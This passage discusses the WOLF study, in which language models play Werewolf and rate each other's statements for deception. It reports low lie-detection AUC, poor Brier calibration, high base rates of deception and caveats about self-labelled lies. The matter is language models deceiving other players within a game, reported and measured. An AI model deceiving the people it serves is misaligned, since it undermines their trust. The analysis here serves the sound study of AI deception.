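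*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) had language models play Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. After each statement, the other players rated their suspicion from 0 to 1. The AUC was 0.55 to 0.58, depending on the player's role. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2 to 0.3, close to the human average of 0.24.

The ratings were also poorly calibrated. Agarwal and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.26 to 0.29. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the rating and the outcome (1 for a lie, 0 for a truth), so lower is better. About 69% of the statements were deceptive, so a player who always answered 0.69 would have scored 0.21. Average suspicion was too low, mostly between 48% and 61%. Raising the ratings would improve the Brier score but would not help anyone tell the lies from the truths.

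Speakers labeled each of their own statements as deceptive or not after making it. Villagers have little reason to lie, yet they labeled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive, apparently including cautious or incomplete remarks. The low AUC may therefore partly reflect how speakers defined deception. The high base rate of deception also limits where corrected ratings would apply. If only 10% of statements were deceptive, ratings calibrated on this game would greatly overstate the chance of a lie, even if the AUC stayed the same.
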